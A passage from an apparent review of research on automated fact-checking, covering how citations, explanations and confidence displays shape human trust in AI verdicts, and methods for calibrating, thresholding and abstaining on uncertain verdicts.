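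For seven of the nine queries, the researchers also prepared a version of the answer with one bad link. The link was broken for five queries and led to an irrelevant page for the other two. Each person in the references group saw the version with the bad link for three of those seven queries. A bad link lowered trust by 0.02 points and willingness to share by 0.01, and neither effect was distinguishable from zero.

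Li and Aral conclude that references create trust even when they are hallucinated, invalid or broken. That is a little stronger than the design allows, because the other links in an answer with a bad link still worked. The 95% interval for the effect of a bad link on trust runs from about −0.05 to +0.01, so a single bad link might cancel up to half of the trust the references had added. The experiment does show that readers hardly reacted to a bad link among good ones. Chatbot users face a similar situation, since chatbots often mix real sources with a wrong one.

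The two queries that the researchers left alone may be more revealing. They couldn't use them for the comparison because Google's original answers were already wrong. The answer about fighting inflation recommended raising government spending and cutting taxes, which are ways to fight deflation, and it cited an article on how governments fight deflation. A reader who looked at that reference with any care could have spotted the problem. Yet inflation was one of only three topics on which references clearly raised trust. (The vaccine answer said that a certain booster was recommended for ages 19 to 26, while its source gave a much wider range. References had no clear effect there.)

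People can't have looked at the sources for long. The group given references spent about six seconds more on each page than the group given the same answers without links, and made about one extra click for every three answers. Both differences shrank as the experiment went on. People who saw a spoiled answer first, when they were clicking most, trusted it no less.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had participants put questions to a commercial chatbot and attached no citations, one or five to its answers. The citations were either relevant to the answer or random. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less than those who did not.

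Checking may lower trust by exposing bad citations, or people who already doubt an answer may be more likely to check, since participants decided for themselves whether to do so. Ding and colleagues had predicted the link between checking and lower trust on the grounds that trusting something means not monitoring it, which would make distrust a cause of checking as much as a result. Under either explanation, citations seem to reassure mostly the people who don't open them.

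### Explanations make wrong verdicts more convincing

A verifier can also explain its verdict, which ought to help readers catch its mistakes. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested this with 80 online workers, 16 in each of five conditions. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a collection whose writers had tried to fool readers. In July and August 2023, GPT-3.5 wrote explanations based on ten Wikipedia passages and judged 78% of the claims correctly.

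Overall, people judged 59% of the claims correctly without help, 73% with the ten passages, and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation. Reading the explanation took one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. On those figures the explanation is the better tool, since it gives the same accuracy in less than half the time. The picture changes once the claims are split by whether ChatGPT was right. These are the shares of correct human judgments:

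| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT's explanation of a claim was wrong, 65% of people's judgments were also wrong. People without help got 51% of the same claims wrong, so the explanations added only about 14 percentage points of error. People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Those who caught a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said it was false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in the Bronx.

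The fourth row shows the remedy Si and colleagues tried. They had ChatGPT argue both that a claim was true and that it was false, then showed people both arguments without a verdict. People's accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the claims ChatGPT had got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on those it had got right. A model asked to defend a false claim will often invent supporting facts. For example, ChatGPT's argument for the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins repeated the ranking as fact, while its opposing argument correctly put him fifth.

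Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the verifier is right. If the percentages in the table held for any verifier, arguments for both sides would work better than a single explanation only when the verifier was wrong on more than 40% of claims. The ten passages would work better than the explanation when it was wrong on more than about 30%. These thresholds are rough, with only 16 people per condition, but they suggest that arguing both sides is a poor choice when the verifier is accurate. It might still make sense for high-stakes claims, where accepting one falsehood does far more harm than several minutes of doubt.

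In the last row, people who had both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than people with the passages alone, so ChatGPT's verdict evidently didn't stop them from reading the evidence. They still did worse than the passages-only group when ChatGPT was wrong, 43% against 54%, though the samples are too small to be sure of the difference. If the difference is real, an explanation can mislead people even when they check the evidence, by influencing how they read it.

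*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared bare verdicts, which Si and colleagues didn't test, with explained ones. The study used 1,192 participants and explanations from GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT. Participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating. The verdict was wrong about half the time. On news headlines, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a wrong explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

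Most of the misleading effect came from the verdict alone, and adding an explanation increased it. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly less misled. People who called themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, more inclined to believe it after a wrong explanation. Explanations for false headlines were less convincing when they were logically invalid, meaning that they could be true without making the verdict true. There was no clear difference for true headlines.

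Danry and colleagues selected the explanations for quality, so a typical wrong explanation may be less persuasive than the ones they tested. They also found that wrong explanations changed people's beliefs more than right ones did. They suggest novelty or emotion as the reason, but people who already lean towards the right answer also have less room to change their beliefs when an AI confirms it.

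Their paper also shows how hard it is to write an answer key. It lists a sample trivia statement, "The black box in a plane is black", as true, and gives as an example of a deceptive explanation that the box is painted bright orange. Flight recorders are bright orange. The effects above come from the news headlines, so this mistake doesn't affect them, but any participant who saw that item and followed the "deceptive" AI was right.

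Explaining a correct warning seems to have much less effect. In *Does Explanation Matter?* (2023), a warning flag lowered people's belief in false headlines about COVID-19, but adding an explanation to the flag didn't lower it further. People rated headlines with an explained flag as slightly more accurate than those with a flag alone, though the difference was barely significant.

### Trusting an explanation and checking it are different things

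*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) most clearly separates the different kinds of trust. Its 800 participants each saw one picture with a short moral scenario, a model's judgment of whether the behavior was acceptable, and the model's step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning came from GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could read images. Some explanations were sound, and others had a deliberate flaw: a missing step, a contradiction, or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the judgment, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

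| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (0.82), so people who said they trusted the system were largely reporting that they agreed with it. Among people who read flawed reasoning, those who noticed an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, almost the same as for sound reasoning. Most people did not notice when steps were missing. This is worrying because omissions were by far the most common flaw in the unaltered reasoning of six models, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of explanations. Automatic checks might not catch these omissions, since they were also the hardest flaw for the tested models to detect.

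People also reported errors more often when the wording was hedged (50.4% of explanations) than when it was confident (40.5%), though their agreement and trust barely changed. These percentages appear to include the sound explanations, so part of the difference may be because confident wording made people less willing to report any error, real or not, rather than less able to spot real ones.

This is a harder test than ordinary fact-checking because readers can't check a moral judgment by looking up a birth date or casualty figure. But the result for missing steps probably applies to fact-checking too. If a verifier accepts a claim after checking only two of its three parts, everything in its explanation will be correct, and the reader has to notice that the third part is missing.

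### Readers who check for themselves, and readers who drop the tool

In most of these experiments people could do little more than accept or reject what they saw. Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, gave 22 people several tools and watched what they did. Participants read an article about the film industry alongside the data behind it, on 1,724 films. A browser extension gave them an automatic checker and a chatbot, both running on GPT-4.1, plus a searchable table and a charting program.

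The researchers had planted six claims whose correct labels they knew: three accurate, two misleading, and one that the data could not settle. They could compare participants' 79 verdicts on these claims with the automatic checker's.

| Researchers' label | Checker agreed | Participants agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 44 of 45 | 42 of 45 |
| Misleading | 12 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| Data can't settle it | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
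| All | 71% | 76% |

The checker almost never rejected an accurate claim, but it accepted most of the misleading claims that it got wrong, and so did the participants. Most of the errors involved one claim, which correctly stated that dramas had the highest average rating and then concluded that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling. Checking the rating would not reveal the problem with the conclusion. Participants' average confidence in their verdicts was 6.35 out of 7.

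The readers got four more of the 79 verdicts right than the checker did, and there was no group without the checker, so the study can't establish whether the checker helped or misled them. It is more informative about behavior. Thirteen of the 22 participants let the AI go first but made the decision themselves, and the group opened the chart program 55 times after seeing the automatic verdict. That is much more checking than Li and Aral observed. But these were university-educated people who used AI nearly every day and had half an hour set aside for the task.

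Some of their checks were also less independent than they looked. Ten participants treated agreement between tools as a reason to stop checking, and some of them counted agreement between the checker and the chatbot. Both used GPT-4.1, so they could easily make the same mistake. Drawing a chart is a better check, but some participants found it too demanding and fell back on AI tools that they trusted less. Participants relied on the tools more than they said they trusted them, which a questionnaire alone would not have shown.

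There is also evidence that people rely on AI too little. In the experiment by Li and Aral, people were slightly less willing (0.14 points on the seven-point scale) to share an answer when they believed AI had written it than when the same text looked like an ordinary search result. Trust was 0.04 points lower, which could be chance. In the headline experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, about half of the people who could open ChatGPT's answers seldom did. One of the 22 readers in the film study used no AI to verify claims, and another stopped using the automatic checker for the rest of the session after its first verdict was wrong.

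The loss of trust in that last case, which Nguyen-Truong and colleagues treat as a collapse, may have been sensible. Suppose a reader thinks a new checker is equally likely to be right 95% of the time or 60% of the time. If its first verdict is wrong, the odds become eight to one that its accuracy is 60%. If the same error comes after 20 correct verdicts, the odds are still more than a thousand to one that its accuracy is 95%. An early mistake should therefore reduce trust much more than a late one, at least when the reader has no other information about the checker's accuracy.

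## How a verifier can measure its own uncertainty

The reader in the film study who stopped using the automatic checker after one mistake could not tell which of its verdicts were doubtful. A confidence score for each verdict could have helped, if the verdicts with low scores were the ones likely to be wrong.

A verifier's verdict can be uncertain for different reasons. The verifier may have found no evidence, found sources that disagree, or misread clear evidence, for example by taking a passage about hospital fees to be about ambulance fees. Each problem needs a different remedy, but a single uncertainty score may not show which one is present.

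Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, calculate a common score, the entropy of the probabilities that a model gives to its possible labels:

u = −Σ p log p

Entropy measures how uncertain a verifier is, but not why. If two passages disagree, the verifier might give 45% to "supported", 45% to "refuted" and 10% to "neutral". If its only passage is vague, it might give 45% to "supported", 10% to "refuted" and 45% to "neutral". The entropy is 0.95 in both cases. Sun and colleagues therefore point the model to phrases in the evidence that agree or conflict, and have it explain its uncertainty in words. To test the explanations, they inserted random words into the input and checked whether the explanations mentioned the words that changed the entropy most. The correlation was about 0.10 at best, where 1 would be perfect, and it was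 negative with ordinary prompting.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) splits a scientific claim into conditions and marks each one as supported, contradicted or missing. Its confidence score loses some of this information. For each essential condition, the score takes the difference between the strongest support and the strongest contradiction found in any sentence, so it is zero both when two sentences strongly disagree (0.9 for support and 0.9 for contradiction) and when the packet contains nothing relevant (0.05 and 0.05). The score for the whole claim is the largest difference among its conditions, so one well-supported condition can hide a doubtful one.

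Verifiers are also poor at recognizing conflicting evidence even when they have a label for it. On the AVeriTeC claims, the best system tested in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* scored about 0.2 out of 1 on the label "conflicting evidence", and some scored zero.

### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compares three scores on 100 trivia questions put to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each score is measured by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

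| Source of the score | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Probability of being right, asked afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three further answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

The two models made only nine and eight errors, so the small differences between measures mean little, but agreement was clearly the weakest. Stated confidence may do much worse on harder material. In *Rethinking LLM Verification* (Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 judged answers to medical exam questions from memory, and the AUROC of its confidence was only 0.69.

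Models also tend to repeat the same few numbers when they state their confidence. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), two methods that rely on stated confidence gave 15 and 22 usable cut-off points on mathematics problems, while a score read directly from the model gave 372. On programming problems, one method gave half the answers its highest confidence value, so it couldn't be used to pick out the safest quarter.

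Token probabilities avoid that problem. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so a developer can compare the probabilities of "supported" and "refuted" where the model gives its verdict. This takes no extra computation, but many commercial models don't provide the probabilities. For longer answers, the probabilities also reflect how predictable the wording is. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares the average token probability with asking the model to check its own answer. When the small model Qwen-7B answered only the 80% of science questions it was most confident about, its error rate was 36.9% using token probabilities and 27.1% using self-checking. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, self-checking helped less, with an error rate of 39.5% against 44.4% for token probabilities, and a different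 way of adding up the token probabilities had a lower error rate than either (37.5%).

A developer can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. A refinement called semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing, so different wording doesn't count as disagreement.

The last option is to train a separate scorer on answers that people have marked right or wrong. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of four small open models. On trivia questions, the classifier did better than semantic entropy for Qwen3 4B, worse for Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, and equally well for Gemma 3 4B. Combining the two scores usually worked best. The classifier needs labeled answers and access to the model's internals.

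### Calibration error

A score can rank verdicts well and still be wrong as a probability. Calibration error measures the gap between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that are right. Suppose a verifier gives 100 verdicts (the numbers are invented):

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
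| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by each row's share of the verdicts: 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 5.5 percentage points.

Recalibration uses labeled data to correct the verifier's confidence scores. Here the developer would show 90% when the verifier outputs 95%, and 70% when it outputs 80%. Fifty verdicts are too few to do this precisely, since the 90% in the top row has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

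A low calibration error doesn't make a score useful. The verifier in the table is right 78 times out of 100, so if it stated 78% confidence in every verdict, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could tell from the scores which verdicts to check. Recalibrating row by row wouldn't separate the errors from the correct verdicts any better, because the verdicts would stay in the same order and the five errors in the top row would remain there.

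A scorer that uses new information can change the order. In *R2VC*, Dixit and Pandey (2026) built a verifier that writes 16 candidate verdicts for each claim, picks one, and estimates the chance that it is right. The estimate comes from a simple statistical formula (logistic regression) fitted to 10,000 labeled claims. Its inputs include the token probabilities, the share of candidates that agree, and how well the cited passages support the verdict. If the estimate is below 60%, the verifier answers "uncertain".

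With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this system was right on 84.7% of FEVER claims, with a calibration error of 1.25 points. Without the calibration step, accuracy was 77.5% and the calibration error was 3.12 points. The plain model, with none of the added machinery, had a calibration error of 1.43 points, so the calibration step mostly repaired damage that the rest of the pipeline had done to the confidence scores. It is encouraging that the formula worked on FEVER at all, because the 10,000 claims behind it came from a different collection, VitaminC, though both draw on Wikipedia.

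### Answering only above a threshold

In selective verification, the verifier gives a verdict only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Two numbers describe the result. Coverage is the share of claims that get a verdict, and selective risk is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. For the 100 verdicts above:

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
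| 95% | 50% | 10% (5 of 50) |
| 80% | 80% | 17.5% (14 of 80) |
| 60% | 100% | 22% (22 of 100) |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives a risk–coverage curve. A useless score would give a flat line at 22%. A perfect score would keep the risk at zero until the verifier had answered 78% of the claims, after which the risk would rise. In the example, no threshold gets the risk below 10% while still answering some claims, so a developer who needs 5% can't reach it with this score.

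Selective risk counts false acceptances and false rejections together. If one does more harm than the other, the developer should set a separate threshold for each verdict.

### A threshold with a guarantee

A developer could pick the threshold that gave the desired error rate on some labeled examples, but with few examples that might be luck. Conformal prediction corrects for this. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, apply it to a verifier that checks whether a cited passage supports a sentence:

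1. Collect n citations that people have labeled unsupported, say 99.
2. Have the verifier score each one. A higher score means that the citation looks better supported.
3. Choose the error allowance α, the share of unsupported citations that may slip through, say 10%.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
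5. Accept citations that score above the threshold and flag the rest.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.62, a citation scoring 0.70 passes and one scoring 0.55 goes to review. The method guarantees at least a 90% chance that the verifier will flag a new unsupported citation.

To prove this, we rank the new citation's score among the 99 old ones. If the new citation is the same sort of thing as the others, its score is equally likely to come anywhere from 1st to 100th. In 90 of those 100 places, it is no higher than the threshold. The argument holds even for a bad verifier, but the threshold then ends up so high that most of the properly supported citations fall below it too.

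The guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have collected, as *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) points out for a related method. With 99 scores, the true catch rate for one particular set will usually be between about 83% and 95%; with 999 scores, it will usually be between about 88% and 92%. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which applies the method to a different kind of classifier, recommends at least 1,000 examples.

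The guarantee also does not cap the share of accepted claims that are false, which still depends on the base rate. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) describes a procedure that does cap this share, by accepting a threshold only if a cautious estimate of the error among accepted claims is low enough. The cap holds only while the base rate stays the same.

A guarantee for one citation also provides little assurance about a whole document. If a report contains five unsupported citations and the verifier catches each with a probability of 90%, it will miss at least one 41% of the time, assuming independent errors. *Calibration Is Not Verification* gives a real example, in which a threshold calculated from individual claims kept 81% to 98% of the supported ones, but almost every answer still contained at least one unsupported claim.

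Tied scores also cause problems. In *ConformalGuard*, a scorer based on GPT-4o produced so many ties that it caught only 56% of the cases it was meant to catch. Breaking the ties at random raised this to 80%, but 17% of the decisions then depended on the random draw, which would be hard to justify to an author whose citation was rejected.

### When the new claims are harder than the old ones

The most important assumption is that the calibration data resemble the claims the verifier will check. Goo and colleagues made their unsupported examples from QASA, a set of questions about research papers, by pairing answers with other passages from the same paper. When they set a target of catching 90% of such examples, the verifier caught 90% of the held-out ones.

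The same threshold caught only 37% of the SciFact passages that people had labeled as on the right topic but not supporting the claim. Even a threshold set to catch 98% caught only 61%. The verifier gave the QASA examples an average score of 0.20 and the SciFact ones 0.50, so the calibration examples had been too easy. Recalibrating on examples from the new source restores the guarantee, but more citations then need review.

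Goo and colleagues report that, with a 90% target, the verifier flagged about 3% of the citations written by one research assistant, OpenScholar, and 6% of those by another, PaperQA2. That leaves few citations to check, but these figures come from the easy threshold, which missed most of the realistic errors.

### The 2026 systems

In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, Yang (2026) gave GPT-5.4 web search, scholarly search and a program for running code, and let it answer "uncertain". On 95 claims, it gave a verdict on 89 and was right on 87 of them, or 97.8%. The same model with plain web search and no option to abstain was right on 93 of the 95. Compared with plain search, the system that could abstain gave six fewer right verdicts and the same number of wrong ones, two. The claims were easy, since GPT-5.4 got 92 right from memory.

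Yang's system had a higher calibration error than plain search (5.1 points against 1.0), but some of the difference may come from the scoring. The calculation counted every "uncertain" verdict as wrong, so it penalized a system for being confident that the evidence was insufficient, even when that was correct.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, used a conformal threshold to delete doubtful claims from answers that GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B wrote after searching Wikipedia. They aimed for 95% of answers to contain no unsupported claims, and they counted an answer as a success even if every claim had been deleted. Out of 100 answers by GPT-6 Luna to Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, about 65 were fully supported before filtering. After filtering, about 15 were fully supported, 2 contained unsupported claims, and 83 were empty.

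The threshold was so strict partly because each calibration set had only 30 answers. With a 95% target, the formula selects the highest score in a set that small, so a single badly scored claim can determine the threshold. The score measured how similar a claim was to the retrieved passages, but a passage can be very similar to a claim it contradicts. Each model also judged whether its own claims were supported, so any error it couldn't recognize was labeled as supported.

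Ranjan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge each option in 1,000 medical exam questions as true, false or unknown, using reasoning it had written beforehand. When the model answered "unknown", the system looked up the option in SNOMED CT, a standard medical terminology, and had the model judge that question's options again.

| System | Test | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, GPT-5.4 | 95 general claims | 93.7% | 2.2% |
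| Yang, GPT-5.4, search without abstention | The same claims | 100% | 2.1% |
| Rehman and Yeh, GPT-6 Luna | Natural Questions | 17.2% | 10.9% |
| Rehman and Yeh, Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 60.2% | 5.4% |
| Ranjan and colleagues, GPT-5.5, first pass | MedReason | 97.6% | 5.8% |
| Ranjan and colleagues, GPT-5.5, after look-up | MedReason | 99.5% | 3.4% |

The rows are not a ranking of the systems, because the tests differ in difficulty and in what counts as an error. Rehman and Yeh count a non-empty answer as an error if it contains at least one unsupported claim.

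### Confident errors

All of these methods depend on errors scoring lower than correct verdicts, but some errors don't, which is the blind-spot problem again. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, all three repeated answers agreed with the original on four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. A verifier that treated unanimous agreement as certainty would have passed all six.

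Phillips and colleagues found the same thing with semantic entropy. Qwen gave many trivia answers, both right and wrong, with no variation, so their entropy was zero and no threshold could separate the right ones from the wrong ones. When the researchers set a strict error target for Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the error rate stayed well above it. Adding the trained classifier to semantic entropy brought the rate much closer to the target. On the hardest of their three tests, though, adding the classifier didn't reliably help the system meet its targets, probably because the classifier is harder to calibrate when the model is often wrong.

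The main failure Phillips and colleagues describe is a model being wrong without being uncertain. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), cites their work, not quite accurately, as evidence that abstention often fails precisely when a model is most uncertain. The difference matters in practice because a cautious threshold on the uncertainty score catches errors the model is uncertain about, but no threshold on that score will catch the rest.

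Many of a fact-checker's confident errors start with the search. Dixit and Pandey examined 250 of their system's errors by hand. Confidence was lowest when the evidence was thin or ambiguous, as it should be. It was highest when the search failed, most often by returning a page about the wrong person or thing. The verifier read that page correctly. A score based only on the evidence packet can't show that the packet is about somebody else with the same name.

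Scores also change with the wording of the request. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and reworded the request for the model's confidence in two ways, one of which was to ask for the probability that the answer was wrong. With a threshold of 0.8, between 4% and 9% of the decisions flipped. Some of Sonnet's flips may be random, since the researchers couldn't control its randomness setting. A developer who edits the prompt still has to recalibrate.

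Errors in the answer key also distort these measurements. Automatic marking put DeepSeek's accuracy at 86%, and checking the supposed errors by hand raised it to 91%. When the key marks a confident, correct answer wrong, the verifier looks overconfident, so a developer who recalibrates on a bad key will lower the verifier's confidence in correct answers.

### What to do with doubtful claims

Abdaljalil and colleagues assume that a false acceptance is worse than a false rejection and that abstaining carries no penalty. Under those assumptions, a verifier would do best never to answer. A more realistic rule is to accept a claim only if the chance that it is false, multiplied by the cost of a false acceptance, is less than the cost of a further check. If a further check costs $2 and a false acceptance costs $50, the verifier should accept only claims with less than a 4% chance of being false.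 The rule requires well-calibrated scores near the top of the scale, where errors are rare and measuring them takes many labeled examples.

When evidence is missing, a verifier should search again, because repeating the question without new evidence achieves little. On 100 of the medical questions, repeating the question raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while the version with look-ups gained 4.2 points on the full set. Only 95 of the 3,996 options triggered a look-up, so the added overhead was small.

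The definitions may not account for the whole gain, however. The second pass corrected 64 of those 95 options, which accounts for only 1.6 of the 4.2 points. The rest must have come from options that the model had already decided and then judged again. The printed prompt for the second pass also included the fact that exactly one option was correct, a large hint that no fact-checker gets. For ordinary claims, the search agent that Pavlíček and colleagues tested made far more model calls than a single search without being reliably more accurate. A developer should therefore set a limit on searching, after which the verifier returns "not enough information".

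If the verifier may have misread the evidence, a different checker can help, as in the two-stage reference checker from *HALLMARK*. This requires one more check for each doubtful claim and a rule for disagreements. Goo and colleagues tested verifiers on 300 citations and found that when one flagged a citation, another called it supported 60% to 80% of the time. If the second verifier's approval is enough to clear a claim, most flags will disappear, including many of the correct ones.

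When evidence conflicts, a person usually has to judge which source to believe, but people can't always settle it either. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), four researchers checked 20 claims with conflicting evidence and often answered "unsure". Reliable background information about the sources improved their accuracy, but background written by AI tended to mislead them.

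Human review is also the slowest option. At four minutes per claim, the time Seo and colleagues needed, checking the 6% of claims on which Yang's system abstained would take about four hours for every 1,000 claims. With an abstention rate of 83%, as for GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, it would take about 55 hours, and the automatic verifier would save very little work. Doubtful claims will probably also take longer than average to check.

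Reviewing only the doubtful claims misses the errors the verifier was confident about. To find those, someone has to check a random sample of the claims it was sure about. If the verifier was wrong about six of 200 such claims, the error rate among its confident verdicts is about 3%, and probably no more than 6% or 7%. Checking 200 claims takes about 13 hours, and the same labels can be used to recalibrate the verifier's scores.

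## How uncertainty can be shown to users

A calibrated score helps readers only if it changes which claims they accept. When a verifier assigns 80% confidence to a verdict, the interface could show the word "verified", a number, a color or a cautious sentence, and each may affect readers differently.

With all of these displays, a sign of doubt can make people distrust correct answers, and a sign of confidence can make them trust wrong ones. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) reports the second problem with a display that colors phrases in a chatbot's reasoning that come from the user's question. The colors cut the time people needed to check an answer from 62 to 47 seconds and helped them recognize correct answers. But when the answer was wrong, the colors tended to convince people that it was right.

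### Judging a display by what people accept

Suppose that readers who see no uncertainty display accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The table compares two displays (all the numbers are invented).

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Reassuring mark | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Warning mark | 70% | 15% | 55 points |

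The gap is the discrimination index J, calculated for the reader instead of the verifier. A survey would probably find that people trust the system more when it shows the reassuring mark, but the mark makes them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

If 90 of 100 answers are right, the warning mark reduces the number of wrong answers readers accept from 4 to 1.5 on average, but increases the number of right answers they reject from 18 to 27. The warning is therefore worth showing only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 3.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

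Many studies of displays measure only how much people trust or like them. *Trust Me on This* (2026) found that people's trust in search-based answers did not always match the answers' quality, and that some participants ignored explanations when they felt sure of the topic.

### Labels, levels and percentages

The simplest display is a single "verified" label, meant to save readers from having to check the answer themselves. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest large test. In June 2025, 5,151 US adults who use AI each looked at a screenshot of one chatbot answer that explained how to care for a snake plant, calculated the acceleration of a block, or gave the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right for some participants and wrong for others. Some screenshots showed high or low confidence with a label, a chat bubble, a percentage (85%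 or 30%), or a sentence accompanied by source icons. Others had source icons alone or no mark.

The researchers assigned high and low marks without regard to whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale, people rated answers with a high mark 0.15 points more accurate than answers with a low one, and right answers only about 0.16 points more accurate than wrong ones. The researchers found no sign that the mark's effect differed between right and wrong answers, so a wrong answer with a high mark would look about as accurate as a right answer with a low one.

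If the marks had always matched the answers, the gap between right and wrong answers would have been about 0.31 points by the same arithmetic, twice as large but still small. The participants had never seen the marks before, and people who had found them reliable might give them more weight.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users about what "confidence" meant to them. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or came from the source. One thought that a confident system had already checked its answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during their interview. The word "verified" is likely to make people think that no further check is needed.

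Graded levels are meant to give readers verdicts between "true" and "false". In *More Than Just Warnings*, Tang, Rohles and colleagues (2025) tested them on 537 US adults. Each participant rated one health post from −10 (certainly false) to +10 (certainly true), saw the verdict of a supposed AI assistant, and could then change the rating. Half of the designs showed the word "true" or "false", and the others showed a pie chart with the probability of each.

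The verdicts changed people's ratings considerably, raising them by an average of 1.76 points when the assistant favored "true" and lowering them by 3.36 when it favored "false". The drop was probably larger because most of the posts had seemed believable at first. Tang and colleagues report that the pie charts led to more nuanced opinions and made people feel better informed and more willing to use the system. Whether the assistant explained a verdict by the post's content or by its source and popularity made little difference, except that people found the content explanations more informative.

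The experiment can't show whether pie charts protect people from wrong verdicts, because the assistant was never wrong. The software also picked the percentages at random, from 60% to 95% for the favored side, whether the post was true or false. Verdicts given at 60% were right every time, so participants who took that number seriously and changed their opinion only slightly changed it too little. A nuanced opinion is an improvement when the evidence is mixed, but these posts were chosen because the science was clear.

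Numerical scores are meant to be more exact than levels. Most people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages for that reason, although a few objected that a percentage is vague unless somebody explains how the system calculated it. In the experiment, percentages produced the lowest initial trust and plain labels the highest. The difference was small, and low trust is reasonable when many of the answers are wrong.

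### Coloring the doubtful phrases

A single score for a whole answer doesn't show users which part to check. Do, Dugan and colleagues scored each part of an answer separately in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024). The question was which films Beyoncé had starred in and with whom. About half of the answer was wrong, including a description of *Austin Powers in Goldmember* as a documentary, and the correct facts were in a Wikipedia passage beside the answer.

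The participants, 104 employees of a technology company, first rated the plain answer and then six marked versions. These versions used three styles of marking, each applied once to phrases and once to single words. One style colored every part of the text on a scale from red to green, another colored only the parts that scored below 0.5, and the third attached a number to each part.

All six versions raised trust, from 2.63 to between 3.21 and 3.62 on a seven-point scale. Participants liked colored phrases best, and they rated the answer easier to check when every phrase was colored (4.74, against 4.29 for the plain version).

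*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) also reports a second experiment, with 104 other employees and answers about medicine and human resources. Coloring every phrase again raised trust, from 2.75 to 3.67, but this time it did not clearly make checking easier. Numbers on single words made checking much harder, with an ease rating of 3.57 compared with 4.81 for plain text. One answer had 39 marked words, which may have been too many.

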